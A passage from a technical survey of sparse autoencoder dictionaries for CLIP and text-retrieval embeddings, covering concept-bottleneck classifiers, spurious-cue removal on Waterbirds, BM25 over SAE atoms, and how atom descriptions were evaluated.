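When $\alpha$ is large, the second term determines the ranking and the original photograph has little effect. An edit that replaced a kitchen with a horse would score as well as one that added a horse to the kitchen. MSCOCO's labels make it possible to test selectivity by counting how many of the photograph's other objects still appear in the results.

Pach and colleagues changed SAE atoms in CLIP's image encoder while it supplied LLaVA, a language model that can take images as input. This steered LLaVA's answers without any change to the language model. The effect of such an edit is harder to predict because many later layers process the edited vectors, so it does not follow from a single dot product. But LLaVA uses patch tokens, not the final embedding, so this result doesn't show that the same kind of edit works on embeddings.

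### Classifiers built on named atoms

Named atoms can also be the inputs to a classifier. A concept bottleneck model first computes an image's concepts, then uses a simple classifier to predict the label from those concepts alone. Rao and colleagues used their SAE code as the bottleneck and trained a linear classifier on it, with an L1 penalty so that each class would depend on few atoms. They trained the SAE once on CC3M and reused it for every classification task. The table compares this classifier's accuracy with that of a linear classifier on the original CLIP embeddings, for two versions of CLIP.

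| Images | ResNet-50, embeddings | ResNet-50, codes | ViT-B/16, embeddings | ViT-B/16, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.3% | 72.9% | 80.2% | 79.5% |
| Places365 | 53.4% | 53.5% | 55.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 88.7% | 87.6% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

Using the codes lowered accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points, and usually by about one or less. The codes also matched or beat most earlier concept bottlenecks, whose concepts researchers had chosen for each task. The best of those earlier bottlenecks reached 72.2% and 79.3% on ImageNet.

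Bhalla and colleagues also report a small loss of accuracy for SpLiCE. On CIFAR-100, a probe trained on codes with only three words per image reached 95%, compared with 97% for the original embeddings. These figures are hard to reconcile with the 70 to 83% that Rao and colleagues report for CLIP embeddings on the same dataset. The two papers used different CLIP models, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

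High accuracy is weak evidence that the atoms are concepts. Any linear classifier on the rebuilt embedding is equivalent to a linear classifier on the code, so a code that reconstructs well will usually classify well, whatever its atoms mean. The classifier on the codes also has more weights to fit, with 8,192 per class for ResNet-50 compared with 1,024 on the original embeddings. Training does not use the atoms' names, so shuffling them would not change the accuracy.

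Each prediction comes with an explanation. Every atom contributes its weight in the code times its weight in the classifier, and the contributions add up to the score. For two photographs of junkyards, the largest contribution came from an atom named "corrosion", followed by "car" for one and "tractor" for the other. The contributions are exact, because deleting an atom changes the score by precisely that amount, but the names can be wrong.

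### Separating birds from backgrounds

Editing such a classifier tests whether its atoms' names are accurate. Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every landbird in the training set appears on land and every waterbird on water, while the test set also contains the opposite combinations. They trained a classifier that used five atoms per class, then either kept only the bird-related atoms or removed only those. The table gives the accuracy for each combination.

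| Atoms used | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 98.6% | 71.3% | 93.3% | 57.5% |
| Bird atoms only | 96.8% | 86.6% | 91.4% | 71.3% |
| No bird atoms | 95.0% | 28.5% | 85.8% | 28.8% |

Both edits had the expected effect. Keeping only the bird atoms raised accuracy by 14 to 15 points on the two combinations missing from training and lowered it by less than 2 points on the others. Removing them made the classifier's predictions depend mostly on the background.

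But neither set of atoms is pure. The background still affected accuracy when only the bird atoms were used, so those atoms don't represent only birds. Accuracy on waterbirds was 20 points higher on water than on land, down from 36 points before the edit. For landbirds, the difference between backgrounds fell from 27 points to 10.

The other atoms also carry information about the birds. On land backgrounds, the classifier without bird atoms predicted "waterbird" for 28.8% of waterbirds but 5.0% of landbirds. If the remaining atoms represented only backgrounds, the two figures would be about equal. Some of the mixing may come from CLIP, which might recognise a duck less reliably in a forest. Whatever the cause, the edit separates birds from backgrounds less cleanly than someone who trusted the atoms' names would expect.

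Bhalla and colleagues made a similar edit with SpLiCE. In the training images of Waterbirds, the average weight of "bamboo" was 0.0196 for landbirds and 0.0007 for waterbirds, which suggested that the background was a false clue. They removed "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and all phrases containing "forest" from a linear probe. Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, while accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. The 12-point gain is close to the 14 points that Rao and colleagues obtained for the same combination. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* reports a 23-point gain on its worst group from a Varimax rotation with only 50 perpendicular atoms, so a useful edit does not require an overcomplete dictionary. The training setups differ too much to rank the three methods.

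### Simpler ways to make the same edit

Someone who has labels can find a direction for glasses without any dictionary. One way is to subtract the average embedding of portraits without glasses from the average embedding of portraits with them. Let $u$ be this difference scaled to length 1. The property can then be removed from an embedding with

$$x'=x-(x\cdot u)\,u$$

On the portraits used to compute $u$, the two groups now have the same average embedding, so every linear classifier gives them the same average score. Setting an SAE atom to zero does not guarantee this. Editing with $u$ also involves no reconstruction error to leave out or add back.

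The difference of means has its own weakness, because it includes whatever else differs between the groups. If 80% of the people with glasses are men but only 40% of the others are, the difference of means contains 0.4 times the difference between the average man and the average woman, so removing it would also remove some information about gender. Using the same proportions of men and women in both groups solves this, but it requires thinking of gender beforehand and having the labels.

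Editing an atom can change more than the intended concept. Raising the "glasses" atom in the Matryoshka SAE moved the gender classifier's output towards male. The original embeddings can also be edited along the direction of a linear probe trained on them, or along the difference between the text embeddings of "a person with glasses" and "a person", which needs no labelled images.

These experiments on image-text embeddings mostly compare atoms with other kinds of atoms, or an edited classifier with the unedited one. Lee and colleagues could have computed a difference of means from the same captions they used to choose their atoms, or from the paired photographs. Comparing that direction with the SAE direction at the same strength would show what the SAE adds.

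Direct comparisons on the inner layers of language models have mostly been unfavourable to SAEs. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that a difference of means detected concepts in Gemma 2 models better than SAE atoms did, and that SAEs were not competitive for steering. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that classifiers built on SAE codes had no consistent advantage over ordinary probes, even when labels were few or noisy. These results may not carry over to dual encoders, because steering a language model means changing the text it generates, which is harder than moving an embedding towards a category. Some of the failures may also come from poor descriptions of the atoms rather than from the atoms themselves.

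A difference of means is the better starting point when someone already suspects a property and can label it. A dictionary is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with "bamboo" in Waterbirds. Researchers can inspect its atoms for possible spurious cues, then remove a cue using a direction computed from labelled images.

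## Sparse codes for text-retrieval embeddings

When both encoders take text as input, a dictionary doesn't have to connect photographs with words, but a query still differs from the passage that answers it. The query is a request of a few words, while the passage may run to a hundred words and cover several topics. Retrieval is also a harder test of the code than choosing among a thousand class names, because the right passage must still rank above millions of others.

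Much of this work uses MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages and search queries labeled with the passages that answer them. The main measure is mean reciprocal rank (MRR), usually computed over the first ten results. Recall@1000 is the share of correct passages that appear in the first thousand results. NDCG@10 measures how well the first ten results are ordered by relevance, where 1 is a perfect order.

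### Families of atoms in scientific abstracts

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, used only documents. They embedded the abstracts of 272,000 astrophysics papers and 153,000 machine-learning papers with an OpenAI model that outputs 1,536 coordinates, and trained separate TopK SAEs for each field. The dictionaries had 3,072 to 12,288 atoms, with 16 to 128 active per abstract. Unexplained variance fell from 23% at the smallest setting to 9% at the largest. Doubling the number of atoms removed only 8 to 12% of the remaining error, while doubling the active atoms from 16 to 32 in the smallest dictionaries removed 20%.

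Atoms split in the larger dictionaries, as they do for images. Within a single dictionary, O'Neill and colleagues also looked for what they call feature families, each made up of a general atom and several specific ones that tend to be active alongside it. The procedure is:

1. Keep only atoms whose names predict their activation well.
2. For each pair of atoms, find the share of one atom's abstracts that also activate the other, and drop links below 0.1.
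3. Keep the strongest links that connect the atoms without forming a loop.
4. Point each link from the more frequently active atom to the less frequent one, and read off the families from the top.

If 200 abstracts activate an atom for spiral galaxies and 150 of them also activate one for galaxies, the link between the two atoms has a strength of 0.75. The "galaxies" atom becomes the parent if it is active more often. The median family had 5 to 7 atoms. In the smallest astrophysics dictionary, parents were active together with their children 11 times as often as the children were with one another, as expected in a hierarchy. In the largest of the three machine-learning dictionaries analysed, the ratio was only 1.2.

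In a dictionary without absorption, a parent should stay active with its children. But families can't show how common absorption is. If the "galaxies" atom had stopped responding to spiral galaxies, it would rarely be active together with the atom for spiral galaxies, and the method would not link them.

O'Neill and colleagues also used atoms to steer searches. They took 50 literature queries per field, set one of each query's active atoms to zero and raised an unrelated one. A language model then compared the old and new results and picked the changed atoms from five options. As a baseline, another language model made the same change by rewriting the query. When the new query had a cosine similarity of 0.75 with the original, the judging model's accuracy was about 20% higher for atom edits than for rewrites. The comparison with a simpler method is useful, but it measures only whether the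 change is noticeable, not whether the new results would help someone who wanted that change.

### Splitting a score into pairs of atoms

Let a query have the code $z$ and a passage the code $w$, both over the same dictionary of atoms with length 1. The dot product of the two rebuilt embeddings is

$$\hat q\cdot\hat p=\underbrace{\sum_i z_i w_i}_{\text{same atom}}+\underbrace{\sum_{i\neq j} z_i w_j\,(d_i\cdot d_j)}_{\text{different atoms}}+b\cdot Dz+b\cdot Dw+b\cdot b$$

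The bridge score of Papadimitriou and colleagues averages such products over many image-text pairs, whereas here the products explain a single score. Two of the offset terms are the same for every passage, so they don't affect the ranking. The term $b\cdot Dw$ affects the ranking because it raises or lowers a passage's score regardless of the query.

With 32 active atoms on each side there are 1,024 products, and at most 32 of them pair an atom with itself. Counting only these is attractive because each one has a single name. But it can change the order of the results. Suppose a query has the atoms "womb" (0.6) and "pregnancy" (0.5), and there are two passages:

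- The first has "uterus" (0.6) and "pregnancy" (0.4).
- The second has "diet" (0.6) and "pregnancy" (0.5).

If the atoms for "womb" and "uterus" have a cosine of 0.7 and all other pairs are perpendicular, the first passage scores 0.45 and the second 0.25. Counting only shared atoms lowers the first passage's score to 0.20 and leaves the second's unchanged, so the second passage ranks higher.

Some of the discarded terms are noise. Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.036, so if all the weights were equal, 992 accidental overlaps would together change the score by about as much as one shared atom does. Dropping the terms removes this noise, but it also removes real links such as the one between "womb" and "uterus".

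### A loss that protects the ranking

An SAE that minimizes squared error may still reverse two passages with similar scores. Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024), in *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, therefore added a term that compares scores before and after reconstruction. For each query $q$, they take 16 relevant passages and turn their scores into probabilities:

$$P(p\mid q)=\frac{\exp(q\cdot p)}{\sum_{p'}\exp(q\cdot p')},\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}=\sum_q\sum_p P(p\mid q)\log\frac{P(p\mid q)}{\hat P(p\mid q)}$$

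Here $\hat P$ is the same probability computed from the rebuilt embeddings. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If two passages have scores of 2 and 1, their probabilities are 73% and 27%. If the rebuilt embeddings score both at 1.5, the probabilities become 50% each and the loss is 0.11. If they instead lower both scores by 0.5, the probabilities don't change and the loss is zero. The term therefore penalizes only errors that change the differences between the passages' scores.

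Kang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on MS MARCO embeddings from two encoders, BGE and MiniCPM. Their atom numbers go up to 194,488, so the expansion factor for BGE's 768-dimensional embeddings is at least 253. With 128 active atoms, the KL term raised MRR from 0.276 to 0.331 for searches that use only the codes. The term is computed from the scores of reconstructed embeddings, so it doesn't directly reward a query and a passage for sharing atoms, but sharing them is one way to get the scores right.

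Park, Kim and Ko (2025) did not use such a term in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 24,576 atoms on the 768-coordinate embeddings of SimLM, a retrieval encoder, using all 8.8 million MS MARCO passages and half a million queries. The table gives MRR on MS MARCO for both groups. The values in the last column come from ranking passages by a plain dot product of the codes.

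| Encoder, active atoms | Original embeddings | Rebuilt embeddings | Codes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE, 32 | 0.361 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| BGE, 128 | 0.361 | 0.346 | 0.331 |
| MiniCPM, 32 | 0.377 | 0.313 | 0.191 |
| MiniCPM, 128 | 0.377 | 0.354 | 0.295 |
| SimLM, 32 | 0.411 | 0.328 | 0.274 |
| SimLM, 128 | 0.411 | 0.371 | 0.316 |

Counting only shared atoms lowers MRR in every row. The loss is largest for MiniCPM with 32 atoms, where the codes alone reach 61% of the MRR of the rebuilt embeddings. For SimLM, part of the loss comes instead from the index, where Park and colleagues keep at most the 24 or 65 strongest atoms of each passage.

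SAE reconstruction hurts the top of the ranking most. With 32 active atoms, SimLM's Recall@1000 fell only from 0.986 to 0.964, while its MRR fell by 20%. On queries from TREC, the US standards institute's evaluation campaign, NDCG@10 fell from 0.714 to 0.589 for 2019 and from 0.697 to 0.582 for 2020. The rank correlation between the old and new lists was still about 0.93. Reconstruction rarely drops the right passage from the top 1,000, but it often moves similar passages ahead of it.

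### Atoms as index terms

A traditional search engine stores, for each word, a list of the passages that contain it. It looks up only the query's words and ranks the passages it finds, often with a formula called BM25:

$$\text{BM25}(q,p)=\sum_{t\in q}\text{IDF}(t)\,\frac{f_{t,p}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,p}+k_1\,(1-\beta+\beta L_p/\bar L)}$$

Here $f_{t,p}$ is how often word $t$ occurs in passage $p$, $L_p$ is the passage's length and $\bar L$ is the average length. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is roughly the logarithm of the number of passages divided by the number that contain the word. A word found in 1% of passages has an IDF of about 4.6, while one found in 90% has an IDF close to zero. The fraction makes each repetition of a word add less than the one before. In a passage of average length with $k_1=1.2$, the fraction is 1 for one occurrence, 1.4 for two and 2.0 for ten. The setting $\beta$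 controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long passages, which have more room to repeat words.

Park and colleagues replaced words with atoms and word counts with weights. With 32 active atoms, this raised MRR from 0.274 for the plain dot product to 0.343, which is also higher than the 0.328 of the rebuilt embeddings. With 128, MRR rose from 0.316 to 0.368. The gain seems to come mainly from giving frequent atoms less weight. In a passage about prices in the 1960s, the strongest of the listed atoms was "Definitions and concept distinctions in text", with a weight of 4.9. Multiplying by IDF reduced that weight to zero and put "Historical financial and social benchmarks 1960" first. But Park and colleagues tuned the formula's settings on the same MS MARCO queries they tested on, which may account for some of the gain.

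The smaller index was 0.57 GB, compared with 26 GB for SimLM's embeddings, and a search on a CPU took 118 milliseconds instead of 924. On a GPU, however, searching the original embeddings took under 6 milliseconds.

BM25 was designed for words, whose frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law: the tenth most common word occurs about a tenth as often as the most common one. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that the frequencies of SAE atoms follow a roughly similar pattern, except for a group at the top that are active almost everywhere. The paper argues that this similarity is why BM25 suits atoms well. On five datasets, BM25 gave the SAE codes an average NDCG@10 of 0.582, against 0.381 for the dot product.

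Their SAE encodes the last-layer vector for each token (a word or part of a word), before the encoder pools these vectors into one embedding. It has 32,768 atoms, with 16 active per token, and was trained on general web text without any queries. The method adds up each passage's token codes and takes the square root of each total. Across the 15 datasets of BEIR, a standard retrieval benchmark, it raised average NDCG@10 from 0.415 to 0.474 for the encoder Contriever and from 0.521 to 0.526 for the newer Nomic. With BERT, a language model without retrieval training, it reached only 0.245.

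These gains don't show that a sparse code can extract more from an embedding than a dot product does, because the token vectors may contain details that pooling discards when it compresses a passage into one vector. The work is evidence about the encoder's last layer, whereas Park and colleagues decomposed the embedding itself.

### What atoms add to words and what they lose

An atom can match texts that use different words. One MS MARCO query is about when a pregnant woman's "womb" rises, and the passage that answers it uses the word "uterus". BM25 on words misses this passage, but Park and colleagues' index finds it through atoms for the anatomy of the uterus and for growth. For 988 of the 6,980 test queries, BM25 did not find the correct passage among its first thousand results. On these queries, the atom index had an MRR of 0.143, compared with 0.185 for SimLM and 0.106 for SPLADE, a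 model trained to add related words to a text.

Atoms separate the different meanings of a word less well. For the query "when does the fall start", the atom index correctly returned a passage about autumn, partly through an atom for solstices and equinoxes. But the query and passage also shared the atom "Varied meanings of 'fall' across contexts", which seems to activate on the word whatever it means. Kang and colleagues' SAE described a passage about divorce lawyers with an atom named "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions".

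Clavié and colleagues used a language model to sort their atoms into categories. About a third responded to a particular word, such as "bridge". Only about a tenth covered close synonyms, such as "buy" and "purchase", and most of the rest represented broad topics, such as archaeology. This suggests that an index of atoms is less like a thesaurus than the womb example implies.

An index of atoms is less precise about names and numbers than an index of words. On MS MARCO, the word index contains 2.7 million different terms, while Park and colleagues' indexes use 11,709 or 18,679 atoms, so most surnames, product codes and dates can't have their own atom. A search using the atom for financial benchmarks in 1960 might return passages about that decade without distinguishing 1963 from 1967.

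The clearest evidence comes from LIMIT, a benchmark on which word matching works almost perfectly but single embeddings fail. In the first 20 results, BM25 on words found 95% of the correct documents, Contriever's embeddings found 3%, and its token-level atoms found 51%. The atoms recover much of what the embeddings lose, but still do far worse than word matching.

Weaker evidence comes from two BEIR datasets, ArguAna and Natural Questions, where Clavié and colleagues attribute some lower scores to the importance of exact wording. But BM25 on words did worse than Nomic's atoms on both (0.40 against 0.46 on ArguAna and 0.29 against 0.58 on Natural Questions), so exact wording can't be the whole explanation. Comparing words and atoms separately on test queries with and without a name or number would measure the loss directly.

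### Explaining why a passage matched

A short list of atoms shared by a query and a passage is easier to read than a thousand coordinate products when someone wants to know why the passage ranked first. But Cai, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *Xetrieval* that the shared atoms can be too vague to explain much. For a question about Marx's theory of profit and a passage on surplus value, the shared atoms from a standard SAE were described as "Economic theory explanations with conceptual frameworks" and "Detailed explanations of concepts".

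The method adds three vectors to each document's own embedding. For each training document, a language model writes a summary, a statement of purpose and a list of questions and answers, and small networks learn to predict the embeddings of these texts from the document's embedding. An atom counts as shared if it is active in the query and in at least one of the document's four vectors. The Marx example then yields "Surplus value and capitalist profit", an atom that is inactive in the document's own code.

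Cai and colleagues tested whether such atoms matter to the encoder, E5-large, by removing the document embedding's component along them. Similarity to the query fell on all seven datasets, and it fell more than when they removed the same number of atoms chosen by a standard SAE. Their control atoms were active in the document but not shared with the query. A stricter control would use atoms that are active in the query but chosen without regard to the document, because removing an atom that points towards the query is more likely to affect the score anyway.

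Cai and colleagues also point out that an atom with zero weight need not be perpendicular to the embedding. An atom's direction can therefore contribute to a match even when the atom is inactive, so a list of shared atoms may be incomplete.

An example from Park and colleagues shows the same problem. For the query "which pathogen depends on living cells", SimLM ranked a passage about immune responses near the top and left the correct one, about viruses, out of the first thousand. Park and colleagues attribute this to an immune-system atom that the query shares only with the wrong passage, and to a virus atom that the query lacks. But multiplying the listed weights of the atoms each passage shares with the query, then adding the products, gives about 35 for the correct passage and 29 for the wrong one. The wrong passage also has an atom with the same description as one of the query's atoms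 but a different number. If the two point in nearly the same direction, the pair adds almost 8 to the wrong passage's total and puts it ahead. These sums are rough because the published list contains only the strongest atoms, with weights scaled by rarity, but the shared atoms it shows do not account for the ranking.

### Who judged the names

Language models wrote or sorted nearly all the descriptions of atoms in these studies. O'Neill et al. and Cai et al. also used language models to judge the descriptions.

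| Work | Written or sorted by | Test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues | GPT-4o | Predict which abstracts activate the atom | GPT-4o-mini |
| Kang and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | None | None |
| Park and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini | Identify passages and predict rankings | Six graduate students |
| Clavié and colleagues | Gemini 3 Pro | Check 500 category labels | People |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Predict which texts activate the atom | Qwen3-32B |

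O'Neill and colleagues tested each name on six abstracts, three of them drawn at random from all those that activate the atom, so the test did not rely only on the strongest examples. The median correlation between prediction and activation was 0.85 to 0.98 for astrophysics and 0.65 to 0.71 for machine learning. Kang and colleagues did not test their names. One of them, "wildcard, subsequences, activation, neuron", was given to an atom active on a query about American football, and probably describes the format in which the language model received the examples.

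Park and colleagues' study is the only one in which people used the names. Given the descriptions of a passage's atoms, the students picked that passage out of ten in 94% of cases. The other nine were random, so knowing the topic was usually enough. The students also predicted which of two passages SimLM would rank higher, with 90 to 94% accuracy. But they also saw the query and the passages, so they could have judged relevance from those alone. Repeating the task without the descriptions would show how much the descriptions helped.

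In a separate test, GPT-4.1 mini tried to pick out the one passage among ten that did not activate a given atom. It succeeded for 86% of atoms when 32 were active and 76% when 128 were active, compared with 46% of SimLM's own coordinates. Cai and colleagues also tested an untrained SAE, a control that the image studies lacked. Descriptions of its atoms predicted activation less well than descriptions of the trained SAE's atoms.

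### Whether queries and passages share atoms

None of these five groups reports how many atoms respond mainly to queries or mainly to passages, but scores from the codes alone give indirect evidence of how much the two sides share atoms. With 32 active atoms, the SimLM codes keep 67% of the original MRR, while the TopK codes that Kaushik and colleagues trained on CLIP kept 44% of ImageNet accuracy. This suggests that the two sides share more atoms when both are text, though the tasks are too different for a firm conclusion. MiniCPM's codes keep only 51%, even with a loss designed for retrieval, so a single modality doesn't guarantee shared atoms.

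Length and role could both produce a split between query and passage codes. A long passage spreads its weight over several topics, so an atom that is strong in the query may fall below the passage's cutoff. Park and colleagues' training data also contain about 18 passages for every query, so errors on queries contribute little to the SAE's training loss. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, addresses the problem in training by adding a contrastive loss that pulls relevant pairs together. It ranks documents by the cosine similarity of their codes. *Tracing Query Expansion Effects through Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2026) compares the atoms of a query with those of a longer version of the same query across a retriever's layers, but does not compare queries with passages.

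The modality score would measure the split directly, with queries in place of images and passages in place of text. Some atoms would legitimately be active only in queries or only in passages, such as one for the phrase "how long does". It would be more serious if the same illness had two atoms, one active in questions about it and the other in the passages that answer them.
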